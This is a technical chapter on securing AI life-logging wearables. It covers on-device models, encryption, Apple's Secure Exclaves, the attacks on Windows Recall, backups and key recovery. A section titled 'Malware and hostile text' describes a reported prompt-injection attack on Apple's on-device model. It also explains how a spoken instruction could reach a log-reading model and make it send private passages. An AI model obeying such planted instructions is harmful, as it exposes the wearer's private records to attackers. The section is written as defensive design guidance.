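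The team's follow-up device, described by Tussa and Heredia (2026) in *The Pen*, is no longer designed to be always available. The wearer presses it to take a photo and holds it down to ask a question. This should save battery power because the device doesn't have to listen for a wake word.

Six people tried it for 12 to 30 minutes each while reading or working at a whiteboard. Choosing when to use it made them feel more in control, and several preferred this to constant use. Taking the device off felt like a clear end to the session, but putting it on did not feel like a clear start. Photos sometimes needed several attempts, which broke people's concentration. Participants were uncomfortable using it around others. They also wanted it to offer help unprompted, which would require the constant sensing that the design avoids. These findings are only suggestive because the study had six people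 and short sessions.

### Camera earbuds tested against smart glasses

Kim and colleagues at the University of Washington built VueBuds by adding a tiny camera to each earbud in a Sony wireless pair. Bluetooth is slow, so the cameras take black-and-white pictures of 324 by 239 pixels, and even those arrive at only 1.4 a second. The wearer's face blocks part of each camera's view. The team cropped the pictures and turned the cameras outward by 5 to 10 degrees, which left a blind spot reaching 19 to 25 centimetres in front of the eyes, closer than most people hold a book.

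Each camera module draws 3.8 mW while it waits and 24.9 mW while it takes and sends pictures, which it does for three seconds per question. At a question a minute, the average is:

(57 × 3.8 + 3 × 24.9) / 60 ≈ 4.9 mW

The Sony earbud has a 65 mAh battery and an advertised life of six hours, so it normally draws about 40 mW. Adding 4.9 mW shortens its battery life to 5.35 hours. Kim and colleagues estimate that it would last 3.5 hours with the camera always on. They calculated these lifetimes from power measurements and advertised figures, without running the batteries down. Their estimates also exclude the power needed to detect a wake word inside the earbud, which the prototype doesn't yet do.

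A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, then answers the question. The team chose the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. The prototype took 2.95 seconds from the end of a question to the start of the model's answer. The team expects that detecting the wake word in the earbud would cut this to 2.15 seconds, because the cameras could start while the wearer was still talking. Also stitching the two pictures into one would cut it to 1.14 seconds, but stitching doesn't always work because the cameras sit on opposite sides of the head.

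In an online study, 74 people rated answers from VueBuds and from Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, which use a larger model in the cloud, without knowing which device gave which answer. Over 17 tasks, VueBuds averaged 3.33 out of 5 and the glasses 3.32, but scores on some tasks differed widely. On a translation task, VueBuds scored 4.1 and the glasses 2.8. On a counting task, VueBuds found six paintbrushes and scored 1.7, while the glasses found seven and scored 4.5.

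Another 16 people wore the earbuds in kitchens, offices and living rooms. Across 130 trials, the system identified 82.5% of the objects they held, read book titles and authors with 94.3% accuracy, and scored 83.8% on translating Korean. Most failures came from the cameras, which performed poorly with small print and glare from metal utensils.

A model running on the wearer's own hardware matched a commercial cloud service on average, which is a good result for local processing. Kim and colleagues call this "on-device" processing, but the hardware was a Mac mini, a desktop computer that the wearer can't carry around the supermarket, where an assistant that reads labels would be most useful. They note that Apple's FastVLM can start answering in 0.8 to 1.2 seconds on an iPhone 16 Pro, but only with a model one-fourteenth the size. They did not test how accurate that smaller model would be with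 their earbuds.

### What a phone can do well enough

The two projects give measurements for most of the steps in a local assistant:

| Step | Where it ran | Time | Accuracy or main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a wake word | Small processor like the one in the earpiece | 0.37 s per check | 73.9% in validation |
| Sorting a request by type | Phone | Tens of milliseconds | Four categories only |
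| Transcribing and answering a question | iPhone 14, mainly with a 1-billion-parameter model | 2–3 s in total | Accuracy not measured |
| Starting to answer about a picture | iPhone 16 Pro, 0.5-billion-parameter model | 0.8–1.2 s | Not tested with the earbuds |
| Starting to answer about a picture | Mac mini, 7-billion-parameter model | 1.39 s | 80.1% over 20 test scenes |

Speech recognition is the easiest of the larger jobs to keep on the phone. Apple's recogniser worked offline and produced words while the person was still speaking. Neither team measured its recogniser's error rate, so it's unclear how much accuracy is lost by avoiding a server. Using a server doesn't guarantee a good transcript, either. *I tried Amazon's Bee wearable* (2026) reports that Bee, which relies on the cloud, left out parts of a conversation and didn't always identify who was talking. Distance from the speaker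 and background noise degrade a recording before any software receives it.

Small models lose more accuracy when a question takes some reasoning. Kim and colleagues compared five models on the same 20 scenes. Moondream, with 1.8 billion parameters, matched the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at recognising objects and reading text. But on questions that required inference, such as how many calories a product contains, Moondream got only 7.1% right. It often returned nothing, a fault that other users of the same software have reported, so the score may exaggerate how badly small models reason. Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, took more than 12 seconds to begin answering because of a known bug, so size alone is a poor guide to how a model will perform in a product.

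Phones and small models have also improved since the iPhone 14 (2022) and Llama 3.2 (2024), so a team starting today could expect better results than the table shows. Server models have improved too, and users will compare a local assistant with the best assistant they have tried.

Much of a life log's processing can wait, unlike a voice assistant's, because only the wearer's live questions need an answer within seconds. The 54,000-word day from the earlier example is about 72,000 tokens. If a small model on the phone could process 200 tokens a second, it would finish the day's log in six minutes, perhaps at night while the phone was charging.

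Apple generates Siri Recap's final summary on a server, although it designs the phone, its processor and its operating system. This suggests that Apple did not think a model small enough to run on the phone could write good enough summaries, at least without using too much battery. A designer with less control over the phone will probably face the same choice.

### What local processing protects

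If every step runs on the wearer's hardware, the company never collects conversations that someone could intercept, review or subpoena, so this protection doesn't depend on the company's good behaviour.

The protection weakens quickly when even one step moves to a server. If only the difficult questions go to the cloud, the passages retrieved to answer them go too. A designer should ask what text leaves the phone and how often, rather than count the steps that run locally. An app could tell the wearer when a question is too hard for the local model and ask before sending it.

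Some requests have to send data off the phone even if the model runs on it. In the everyday trial of VisionClaw, 19% of interactions involved shopping and 14% involved communicating with other people. A local model could choose the product or draft the message, but the order or message still has to be sent. Recalling something from memory, the task most like searching a life log, made up 12% of interactions.

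Local processing still leaves the log open to thieves, partners and malware on the phone, and bystanders still have no say. Wearers may not notice the protection they get. Some people who tried VueBuds worried about their pictures streaming to the cloud, although the system never sent them there.

### Companies can withdraw local processing

Some Echo speakers used to have a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which processed the audio of spoken requests on the speaker and kept it out of Amazon's cloud. It worked on only three models, and only for US customers who used English, according to *Amazon echo discontinues do not send voice recording setting*. In March 2025, Amazon emailed the people who had turned it on that it would stop working on 28 March. They had about two weeks' notice, judging by the dates in Jackson's *Do You Hear What I Hear?* (2025).

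BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon* quotes Amazon's explanation that Alexa's new generative AI features "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud". Amazon moved the affected owners to a setting called "Don't save recordings" unless they chose otherwise. Under this setting, the speaker sends its audio to Amazon, which deletes the recording after processing the request.

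Amazon replaced the setting that limited where the audio went with one that limits only how long Amazon keeps it. An owner can notice a speaker sending data, but has to trust that Amazon deletes it. Owners who decline to save recordings now also lose Alexa's personalisation features, as The Conversation's *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will be sent to Amazon* (2025) explains.

The Star's *Amazon ends little-used privacy feature that let Echo users opt out* (2025) describes the setting as little used, so the change probably affected few people. But Amazon removed the option on 28 March from speakers that people had already bought and that could still process speech as well as before. This matters to anyone buying an always-on device, because any company that controls the device's software can do the same when it wants to offer features that the hardware can't run.

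When Amazon bought Bee in July 2025, the company was working on moving its AI processing from the cloud to the device. Shein (2025), in *Amazon's Acquisition of AI Wearables Company Bee Creates a Buzz*, was unsure whether the plan would survive the sale. SiliconANGLE reported that the move would involve a more powerful device. Bee apparently also told the technology YouTuber Becca Farsace about a demonstration version that ran entirely locally.

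*I tried Amazon's Bee wearable* reported in May 2026 that Bee stored its data in the cloud and that Amazon had given no update on the local version. Amazon has since launched two new Bee devices but has announced no date for local processing, so a Bee bought now is best judged as a cloud product.

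## Securing a life log stored on the device

A life log kept on the phone still needs protection from thieves, partners and malware. The first layer is encrypting its files. The designer then has to decide where to keep the keys, which software can handle the raw audio, and what the wearer must do to open the log or delete part of it.

### Encrypting files with the passcode

An iPhone encrypts each file with its own random key k. It then encrypts k with a second key K, which it computes from the passcode and a secret number built into the chip:

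K = KDF(passcode, device secret)

stored file = E(k, data), stored key = E(K, k)

A key derivation function (KDF) is a deliberately slow calculation that turns a short passcode into a key. Because the calculation also needs the device secret, a thief has to guess passcodes on the phone, rather than copying the storage and guessing on a faster computer.

Apple tunes the calculation to take about 80 milliseconds. At that speed, trying every four-digit passcode takes 13 minutes, every six-digit passcode 22 hours, and every six-character mix of lower-case letters and digits about five and a half years. The phone also adds growing delays after wrong guesses and can erase itself after ten, so these times matter only if an attacker finds a way around the delays.

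A life log is harder to encrypt than stored photos because it grows while the phone is locked. Under the strictest iOS setting, the phone discards the encryption key seconds after locking, and the app can no longer open its files. By default, third-party apps use a looser setting that keeps the key in memory from the first unlock until the phone restarts. An attacker who seizes a phone in that state and can break into its memory can read the log without the passcode.

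A pair of matching keys solves most of this problem. The app can add entries while the phone is locked, using a public key that can only encrypt. Decrypting them requires the private key, which is unavailable until the wearer unlocks the phone. Apple offers developers a setting that works this way.

Summarising the log overnight is also difficult because the software must read the day's transcript while the phone is probably locked. One compromise is to keep a separate key for the current day available until the summary is finished, then destroy it. An attacker who got into the locked phone could then read one day of the log instead of a year.

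### Keeping keys in security hardware

On an iPhone, a separate processor called the Secure Enclave handles the encryption keys. According to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, it is designed to keep data secure even if an attacker takes over the kernel, the core of the main operating system. Windows PCs have a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) that does a similar job.

Security hardware that stops an attacker from copying a key may still let them use it. Once the wearer has unlocked the log, malware that controls the app can use the hardware to decrypt entries. The attacker has to do this on the phone while the key is available, which is much less convenient than stealing the key and reading the log elsewhere.

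### Isolating the microphone and camera

Apple's Secure Exclaves are isolated compartments that protect sensor data, unlike the similarly named Secure Enclave, which protects keys. The Eclectic Light Company's *Do M4 chips have a new security processor?* (2025) explains, based on Apple's published source code, that exclaves run on the main processor's cores or on the neural engine, the part of the chip that runs AI models.

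Apple described the design in November 2026, shortly after introducing HomeView, a smart display that recognises up to six people by face and voice. *Secure Exclaves and Ambient Sensing* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple as saying that the main operating system, apps and Apple cannot access data that an exclave processes.

*Apple details Secure Exclaves, isolated runtimes for camera and microphone data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes two modes for the sensors. In ambient mode, the exclaves analyse the sound and pictures, pass on a few facts and discard the rest. In active mode, used for things like video calls, the operating system receives the full stream and the user sees an indicator.

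The Japanese news site Mac OTAKARA's *常時マイク・カメラオンの時代に、Appleはいかにして「プライバシーの矛盾」を破綻させずに解決したのか？* (2026) describes how a HomeView handles data when somebody walks up to it. One exclave receives the camera's frames and extracts any faces, while another cleans up the sound. A third compares both with the faces and voices the household has enrolled. This third exclave runs the AI models on the neural engine, which wipes its local memory when it switches between ordinary and isolated work. Apart from alerts that somebody may be there, the operating system receives only the person's identity and position and a confidence score.

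Even this small output can be sensitive, because a month of names, positions and times would show when each household member is usually at home.

The Secure Page Table Monitor enforces the separation. It has more authority than the kernel and controls which software can use which part of memory, so even a hijacked kernel can't access an exclave's memory. The kernel still gives exclaves their processor time, so an attacker who controls it could presumably stop one from running. Exclaves can send the operating system only the types of message that Apple defined in advance. Apple also proved mathematically that the code of the microkernel, the small core on which the exclaves run, matches its specification.

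### Protecting the recording indicator

A light wired directly to the microphone is hard to tamper with, but on an always-listening device it would always be on. Qureshi (2026), in *How Apple’s HomeView Keeps Your Camera and Mic Data Private*, points out that users then couldn't tell background listening from active recording. If software controls the light, malware may be able to keep it off. heise online's *MacBook Neo* cites researchers who reported that iPhone spyware could turn on the camera and microphone without showing the indicator, at least on iOS 18.

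Apple's new controller holds back the full sensor stream until the indicator has been lit long enough for somebody to notice it. On HomeView, the controller operates the light directly. The newest iPhones draw the indicator on the screen, so an exclave checks that its pixels are bright enough and that nearby ones don't obscure it. Pogorelec's list of devices with protected indicators includes the iPhone 18 Pro, iPhone 18 Pro Max, iPhone Duo, MacBook Neo and HomeView, but not the Apple Watch.

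Security researchers have already broken into exclaves. *Exclave Exploitation and the Camera Indicator Lights* (Tsai, 2026) quotes from the abstract of a talk that Stefan Esser is due to give at the Black Hat Asia conference. Esser's team used one bug in an exclave service to gain a foothold on older devices. An AI agent then found more bugs, until the team could run its own code on the newest devices and move between exclaves, and the team targeted the camera indicator light.

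The quoted abstract doesn't mention extracting audio or video, so it's too early to tell how much of Apple's promise the attack breaks. The first bug was in a service that runs on top of the microkernel. Apple's proof concerns the microkernel itself, so it can't rule out bugs in such services.

For a life log, exclaves mainly protect the raw capture. Apple also uses them for Siri Recap, and AppleInsider's *Apple Watch Series 12 Siri Recap listens all day* (2026) reports Apple's claim that the hardware prevents the company from accessing the audio. But the wearer has to be able to read the recap, so text must leave the isolated area, and that text contains far more than a name and a score. The features that Pogorelec lists are all Apple's own, so a start-up making a pendant shouldn't count on having the same protection.

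### Authentication before viewing

People often hand over unlocked phones to show a photo or let a child play a game. A life-log app can keep others from reading the log by asking for a face or fingerprint again before it opens. The phone's security hardware should allow the log's decryption key to be used only after that check succeeds. If the app only puts a lock screen in front of files it can already read, an attacker can bypass the screen and read the files directly.

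Many apps accept the phone's passcode when face recognition fails, which lets in any partner who knows it. The partner can also use the passcode to add their own face or fingerprint. On iOS, developers can stop that from unlocking the log by protecting it with a key that stops working when the enrolled faces or fingerprints change. The wearer also loses access if they set up face recognition again, so they need a recovery code kept somewhere the partner won't find it.

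### Deletion by destroying keys

When an app deletes or overwrites a file, the old contents may stay in the phone's storage for a while. Flash memory wears out with use, so its controller spreads new data around the chip instead of immediately overwriting the old data. Destroying the file's encryption key is faster and more reliable, because any leftover data is then unreadable.

The phone could encrypt each day of a life log with its own key. At 32 bytes each, a year of keys would take up less than 12 kilobytes. The phone would store these day keys in flash memory, encrypted with a master key K that the security hardware protects. To delete the log for 14 March, the software creates a new master key K′, encrypts the other 364 day keys with it, and has the hardware erase K. Even if an old encrypted copy of the 14 March key survives in flash, nobody can decrypt it without K.

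The app must encrypt that day's summary and embeddings with the same key, or Dana's hospital date will still be readable after the transcript is deleted. A weekly summary draws on seven days, so the app has to rewrite it whenever the wearer deletes one of them.

### Windows Recall: the 2024 database

Microsoft's Recall is the best public test of a local life log, although it records a computer screen instead of a room. It takes a screenshot every few seconds, recognises the text and lets the user search it. Microsoft announced it in May 2024 for a new range of laptops. The company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that users' information would be safe because Recall works locally, according to ITPro's *New Microsoft Recall feature is a 'security nightmare'*.

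The security researcher Alexander Hagenah released TotalRecall, a tool that extracted and displayed everything in Windows Recall's main database. "The database is unencrypted. It's all plain text," Hagenah said in *This Hacker Tool Extracts All the Data Collected by Windows’ New Recall*. Disk encryption didn't help much, because Windows decrypts files for the programs that a logged-in user runs. Microsoft put Recall on hold in June 2024, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*.

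### The redesigned Recall

Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes the new design, which has nearly every layer discussed above. Recall is off unless the user turns it on. It encrypts each screenshot with a separate key. The TPM protects the keys, and only code in an enclave can use them. The enclave is a trusted execution environment that Windows isolates with a hypervisor, software that runs beneath the operating system. Recall also encrypts its embeddings and searches them within the enclave.

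To search the log, the user must authenticate through Windows Hello, Microsoft's system for signing in with a face or fingerprint. Once the user has set up Recall, it accepts a PIN as a fallback. Access expires after a time, and Recall limits repeated queries. Microsoft's security team tested the design for months, and an outside firm also tried to break in. Recall reached the general public in April 2025.

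### Hagenah's 2026 finding and Microsoft's reply

Hagenah's second tool, TotalRecall Reloaded, attacks the program that shows Recall's timeline on the screen, rather than the encryption or the enclave, which Hagenah calls "rock solid". That program has to receive decrypted data, but it runs outside the enclave with little protection from other software in the same user's account. Malware could get inside it without administrator rights, wait for the user to authenticate, and copy the full log.

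Windows Central's *The vault is solid, the delivery truck is not* reports that, without authentication, the tool could take the most recent screenshots and some metadata, and could also delete the entire database.

Hagenah sent Microsoft a full report on 6 March 2026. Microsoft closed the case on 3 April, saying that the behaviour "operates within the current, documented security design of Recall". David Weston, a vice president at Microsoft Security, said that the tool did not bypass a security boundary and that the timeout and query limits reduce the impact. PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again* reports both this statement and Hagenah's view that "the trust boundary ends too early".

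Microsoft is right that it had disclosed the design, because in 2024 it described the Recall display as untrusted and outside the enclave. Windows also does little to protect one ordinary program from another run by the same user, so malware running as that user can already read the user's documents and take screenshots. Any life log has to decrypt an entry before somebody can read it.

But malware that takes its own screenshots captures only what appears after it arrives, whereas a Recall user who opens the timeline to find one receipt can expose months of history. Microsoft had also written that its timeout restricts malware trying to "ride along" with a user's authentication, which is how Hagenah's tool works. In the same document, Microsoft tells users that snapshots are available only after they authenticate, which is hard to reconcile with the tool's ability to obtain recent snapshots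 without authentication. Weston did not address that discrepancy in his statement.

Microsoft's argument about its definition of a security boundary is reasonable, but Hagenah's finding is more useful to someone deciding whether to turn Recall on. The redesign was still a large improvement. In 2024, malware could copy the database at any time, whereas now it can generally do so only after the user opens the log.

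A life log is better protected on a phone than on a Windows laptop, because iOS and Android run each app in a sandbox that stops it from reading or altering other apps. An attacker has to break the sandbox before reaching the log. If the log also syncs to a Windows laptop, the attacker can target that copy instead.

Windows Central reports that Microsoft has put Recall under review, and that Signal and the Brave browser now block it from capturing their windows.

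### Theft and household access

A thief gets little from a locked phone with a well-encrypted log, unless they watched the owner type the passcode. Apple's Stolen Device Protection addresses this by requiring a face or fingerprint, with no passcode fallback, for certain actions away from familiar places. A life-log app could apply the same rule everywhere. Owners can also erase a lost or stolen phone remotely (Apple, 2026), but it has to be online to receive the command.

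The wearable is easier to lose than the phone, and it may not have a passcode. It should store only data it hasn't yet sent to the phone, encrypted with the phone's public key. A pendant out of range for three hours would hold about 32 megabytes of compressed speech, none of which could be played by someone who found the pendant.

Access by someone in the household probably affects more wearers than theft does. Stolen Device Protection can be less strict at home, where a partner is most likely to pick up the phone. Security researchers compared the original version of Recall to stalkerware, which people install to spy on a partner. With a life log, the partner doesn't have to install anything and only needs to open the log the wearer already keeps.

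A partner with the passcode could also turn on recording or lengthen the retention period and come back later. Recall requires authentication to change its security settings, and a life log should too. It could also show the wearer when somebody last opened it. But a partner may demand that the wearer unlock the log, and courts in some places can compel people to unlock devices. These measures don't help then, and only entries the wearer has already deleted are safe.

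### Malware and hostile text

Since malware may be able to use the log whenever the wearer does, a designer should limit how much each authentication releases. In the earlier example, six hours of speech a day produces about 270 passages, or nearly 99,000 a year. If the log releases at most 20 passages per authentication and the wearer opens it five times a day, malware could collect 100 passages a day, and the log would grow faster than the malware could copy it. However, malware that can choose the searches could find sensitive passages first by searching for words like "hospital" or "password", so the limit works best when only the wearer can enter a query.

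Attackers can also get in through the local AI model. In a prompt injection attack, they hide instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. AppleInsider reports that researchers at RSAC attacked the language model built into Apple's operating systems with text that looked like nonsense and disguised characters, and succeeded in 76 of 100 tests. They told Apple in October 2025, and Apple strengthened its protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. The researchers knew of no attacks on real users.

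They didn't test a life log, which may be more exposed because it records any speech within earshot. Even if the model runs locally, an instruction spoken by a stranger or played in a podcast or advertisement could end up in the transcript and reach the model weeks later, when the wearer searches for something related.

The damage depends on what the model can do. If it can only write an answer on the screen, the wearer gets a wrong answer, but if it can also send messages or open web pages, it could send private passages to an attacker. The safest arrangement is to give the model that reads the log no way to send anything, and to have the wearer approve the exact text of any message based on the log.

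### Backups and sync can move a local log to a server

A log can leave the phone through backups even if the app never contacts a server. On an iPhone, the standard iCloud backup includes most app files unless the developer excludes them. Apple holds the keys to these backups by default, but owners can turn on Advanced Data Protection to keep the keys on their own devices. If owners back up to a computer without setting a backup password, other people who use that computer may be able to read the log.

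Android's automatic backup uploads up to 25 megabytes per app unless the developer turns it off, which is enough for 83 days of transcripts at 300 kilobytes a day. Once the app's data exceeds the limit, Android stops backing it up, so the wearer could have an online copy of their first few months without knowing that it exists or is out of date. Recent versions of Android encrypt the backup with a key that depends on the screen lock, which should prevent Google from reading it. Even with that encryption, a company would be wrong to say the log "never leaves your phone."

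Other features can copy parts of the log too. A photo from smart glasses may go into the phone's shared photo library, which syncs to the cloud. A reminder can appear on every device signed in to the same account, and a crash report might contain a fragment of a transcript.

Backups can also undo a deletion. If last night's backup contains both the files for 14 March and the key that decrypts them, anyone who can open the backup can recover that day's log, even after the wearer destroys the key on the phone.

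A developer can prevent this by excluding the log from backups or by keeping its keys in hardware that never exports them. With either choice, a wearer who loses or breaks the phone can lose years of records. Wearers who can't accept that risk need a second copy, usually made through end-to-end encrypted sync.

### A checklist for local storage

A team can test most of these choices on a spare phone with an invented life log.

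| Design choice | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|
| Make past days unreadable while the phone is locked | A forensic tool opens last week's transcript on a locked phone |
| Keep the master key in security hardware | The log opens after somebody copies its files to another device |
| Encrypt recordings on the wearable with the phone's public key | Someone who finds the pendant can play its audio |
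| Isolate raw audio from the operating system | Sound turns up in another app or a crash report |
| Release the full sensor stream only when the indicator is visible | An app receives audio while the indicator is off |
| Require a face or fingerprint, with no passcode fallback | A partner who knows the passcode opens the log, perhaps after adding their own face |
| Release only the entries the wearer asked for | One search makes the whole history available |
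| Protect the program that displays the log | Other software in the same account can read what it receives |
| Give the model that reads the log no way to send data | A sentence planted in a conversation triggers a message |
| Give each day its own key, covering summaries and embeddings too | A search still finds something from a deleted day |
| Keep the log and its keys out of ordinary backups | The log reappears when the owner restores a backup to a new phone |

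## Encrypting a life log stored in the cloud

The wearer needs a second copy of the log in case the phone breaks, and that copy is usually stored on a company's servers. Almost every maker calls this copy encrypted, whether the encryption applies only in transit, at rest, or end to end.

### Who can read a stored transcript

Suppose the phone uploads the transcript of the bus-stop conversation, with Dana's hospital date in it. The table shows who can read it at each moment:

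| Moment | Encrypted in transit only | Encrypted at rest with the company's keys | End-to-end encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | Nobody on the network | Nobody on the network | Nobody on the network |
| Arrival at the server | The company's software and anyone who controls it | The company's software and anyone who controls it | Nobody |
| Storage, perhaps for years | Anyone who gets the disk or a copy of the database | Anyone who can use the company's key | Only someone with the wearer's keys |
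| A search in March | The company's servers | The company's servers | The wearer's device |
| After the wearer loses every device | The company, which can restore the log | The company, which can restore the log | Only someone with a working recovery method |

Encryption at rest does little to protect a transcript from faulty software. The server decrypts the transcript for any request that passes its permission checks, so a mistake in those checks gives a stranger readable text. Encryption at rest also doesn't stop people the company has authorised from reading the transcript. Overseas reviewers saw private footage from Meta's smart glasses, according to the OECD's *Meta's AI Smart Glasses Expose Sensitive User Data to Overseas Reviewers* (2026).

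Plaud, which sells AI recorders, advertises AES-256 encryption at rest and TLS 1.3 in transit. Both are strong, standard methods. Plaud's support site says "stringent access controls" mean only the data's owner can access it, but those controls are rules in software, and a programmer can get them wrong.

According to Apple's *iCloud data security overview*, the company holds the keys to Voice Memos and Notes by default, but only the user's trusted devices hold them if the user turns on Advanced Data Protection. An outside developer who stores a life log in iCloud therefore can't assume it is end-to-end encrypted, because that depends on the user's settings. The developer also has to mark database fields as encrypted for Advanced Data Protection to cover them. It is safer for the app to encrypt the log before uploading it.

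### Creating keys and adding devices

To encrypt the log end to end, the phone creates a random key k for the day and encrypts the transcript with it. Each device also has its own public key P and a private key that never leaves it. The phone encrypts k with each device's public key, which engineers call wrapping the key, and uploads the results:

stored transcript = E(k, transcript)

stored key for the phone = E(P_phone, k)

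stored key for the laptop = E(P_laptop, k)

The server now has everything except a private key, so it can't open any of it.

Wrapping 365 day keys separately for each of three devices would produce 1,095 wrapped keys a year, and a new tablet would need its own wrapped copy of every old key. Products can avoid this with an account key, A. The phone encrypts each day key with A and wraps only A for each device, so adding the tablet takes one new wrapped key.

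The phone has to verify that the public key it uses to wrap A belongs to the right tablet. The two devices usually exchange public keys through the company's server, so a dishonest company could substitute its own public key for the tablet's. The phone would then give the company the key to the whole log. A common defence is to have the user compare or type a code that one device shows on its screen, which the server can't fake.

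Apple's *Secure keychain syncing* describes how an existing device approves a new one. The existing device adds the new device's public key to a list of trusted devices, then signs the list with its own private key and with a key computed from the account password. Apple stores the list but can't validly change it without a device's private key.

Encryption doesn't keep out a partner who can unlock the phone. If the passcode is enough to approve a new device, the partner could add their own tablet in a couple of minutes and read every later entry on it. A life-log app should require a face or fingerprint scan before approving a device, and then notify all the user's other devices.

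### Recovery after losing every device

If a wearer loses the only phone that holds the private key, the company still has the encrypted log but can't open it. Most people would be far more upset to lose years of memories this way than to have a company employee read them, which is why many companies keep a spare key.

With end-to-end encryption, the wearer is responsible for keeping a backup way to recover the log. Before users can turn on Advanced Data Protection, Apple makes them set up a recovery key, a long code to store somewhere safe, or a recovery contact, a person they trust to help. If those fail, Apple can't recover the data.

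Many people will lose a long code, so companies also offer recovery with a short one. The phone encrypts the account key with something the wearer already remembers, which for Apple is usually the device passcode. Anyone with a copy of the encrypted key could quickly guess a six-digit passcode, so the company protects the encrypted key with hardware security modules, tamper-resistant computers that limit the number of guesses.

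Apple's *Escrow security for iCloud Keychain* describes how a user recovers a keychain from escrow. The user signs in with the account password, replies to a text message and enters their security code. The device proves that the code is correct without sending it. Each hardware security module counts the attempts separately, and most of the modules must agree before they release the escrow record. After ten failed attempts, they destroy the record. Ten guesses have a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a random six-digit code, but people often choose birthdays, and someone who has watched the wearer type the code needs only one guess.

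This arrangement fits the definition of end-to-end encryption only loosely, because a copy of the key exists outside the user's devices. That copy stays secret only if the modules work as the company describes. Apple says it destroyed the access cards that would let anyone change the modules' software. Meta uses similar modules to hold recovery codes for encrypted chat backups. In *The HSM-based Backup Key Vault* (2026), Meta promises to publish evidence that it sets up the modules securely, which outsiders could check.

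Usability and secrecy conflict when an owner has lost every device and needs to regain access. The system can then verify the owner only through something they know or someone who vouches for them, and an impostor may have the same knowledge or persuade the same friend. Stricter checks keep out more impostors but also lock out more owners who have forgotten the required information.

Recovery features can give a provider access to end-to-end encrypted data. Apple's Messages in iCloud, for example, is end-to-end encrypted, but if the user also has iCloud Backup on, the backup contains a copy of the messages' key. By default Apple can open that backup, so it can read the messages too.

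Meta stores encrypted Messenger chats in a system called Labyrinth. In *The Labyrinth Encrypted Message Storage Protocol* (2026), Meta writes that most users care most about storing and recovering their messages successfully. Meta (2026) says the latest version helps messages survive lost devices and long gaps between sign-ins. Senders can now encrypt a backup copy with the recipient's public key, so the recipient's phone doesn't need to be on. A pendant could similarly encrypt each recording with the wearer's public key and upload it even when the wearer's phone is dead.

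### Removing a device, or the company

A stolen laptop still has the account key, and the server can't reliably erase it. The wearer's phone can only protect new entries. It removes the laptop from the device list, creates a new account key A′, wraps A′ for the remaining devices and uses it for entries from then on. The server should also stop sending data to the laptop. Entries already on the laptop's disk are protected only by the laptop's password.

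Labyrinth is designed to prevent a removed device from reading new messages, even if the server violates the protocol. The protection begins once all the other devices have received notice of the removal, so a tablet that is switched off can delay it. Meta has rolled out this mechanism in Messenger but does not yet enforce its use in the protocol.

A user can end the company's access in much the same way. According to Apple's *Advanced Data Protection for iCloud*, when someone turns on Advanced Data Protection, the phone makes Apple's security modules delete the keys they hold. It then creates new keys, which Apple never receives, for data written from then on. The user can change the setting only from a trusted device. But turning it off uploads both the old and the new keys, so Apple can then read nearly everything the user stored while it was on. A life log with this kind of switch should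 warn the wearer that turning the protection off gives the company access to past recordings as well as future ones.

### What the server can no longer do

A server without the keys can't search or summarise the log, or detect that Dana goes into hospital tomorrow and remind the wearer about the cat. The company also can't run a better model over last year's transcripts or investigate a complaint that a summary was wrong. Meta gives ease of debugging as one reason it doesn't yet fully guarantee all of Labyrinth's privacy goals.

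Reading the log in a web browser becomes awkward too. Advanced Data Protection turns off access through iCloud.com by default. A user who turns it back on has to approve each visit on a trusted device. For the next hour, that device will upload the keys for whatever the user opens, so Apple's servers can read that data during the visit.

### Searching a log the server cannot read

The simplest way to search an encrypted life log is to do it on the phone. At 1.7 MB of embeddings a day, a year's index takes up about 620 MB. A phone that reads its storage at 1 GB a second could compare a question with every passage in about 0.6 seconds. A new phone would need roughly eight minutes to download the index at 10 megabits a second. Proton Mail, an encrypted email service, already searches the text of messages on the user's device. The phone can also write reminders overnight, within iOS's limits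 on background work.

Watches and web browsers may have no room for the index, and then the server has to help. One cheap method replaces each word with a scrambled label:

label = MAC(key, "hospital")

A message authentication code (MAC) always gives the same label for the same word and key, but nobody can compute the label without the key. The phone uploads a list of labels, each with the entries that contain its word. To search for "hospital", the phone sends that word's label, and the server returns the matching encrypted entries. This is almost as fast as ordinary search, but the company can see which searches repeat and how many entries match. Islam, Kuzu and Kantarcioglu showed in 2012 that somebody who knows which words tend to occur together can use such patterns to work out the words.

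*Homomorphic encryption* hides more, because it lets a server calculate with numbers it can't read. Given encrypted versions of 3 and 5, the server can produce an encrypted 8 without learning any of the three numbers. Embedding search consists mostly of multiplying and adding, so a phone can send an encrypted question and receive encrypted similarity scores.

*Private information retrieval* uses this to fetch one record without revealing which. To get the third of four records, the phone sends encryptions of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The server multiplies each record by its encrypted number and adds up the results:

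0·x₁ + 0·x₂ + 1·x₃ + 0·x₄ = x₃

The answer is still encrypted, and only the phone can decrypt it. The server has to process every record for each query, since skipping one would reveal that the phone hadn't requested it.

Three research systems give a rough idea of the overhead. In 2023, Alexandra Henzinger and colleagues published SimplePIR, a retrieval scheme, and Tiptoe, a private web search engine. In 2025, Jiawen Zhang and colleagues published NEXUS, which runs a language model on encrypted text.

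| Method | Measured cost | Use in products |
|---|---|---|
| Private retrieval from a 1 GB database (SimplePIR) | 121 MB download once, then 242 kB a query and about 0.1 s of one processor core | Apple uses private retrieval for some image features |
| Private search of 360 million web pages (Tiptoe) | 2.7 s, about 60 MB of traffic and 145 core-seconds a query | Apple uses homomorphic encryption to match landmarks in photos |
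| One pass through a small language model (NEXUS) | 37.3 s on graphics processors and 164 MB | Research only |

Judging by these figures, private retrieval seems inefficient for one person's text. A year of transcripts is about 110 MB, so downloading all of them to the phone would use less data than SimplePIR's initial download. Retrieval makes more sense with a large database that many people share. Apple uses it to fetch ready-made images that match common phrases, without finding out which phrase a device looked up. A life-logging device could use it to identify a landmark or a caller.

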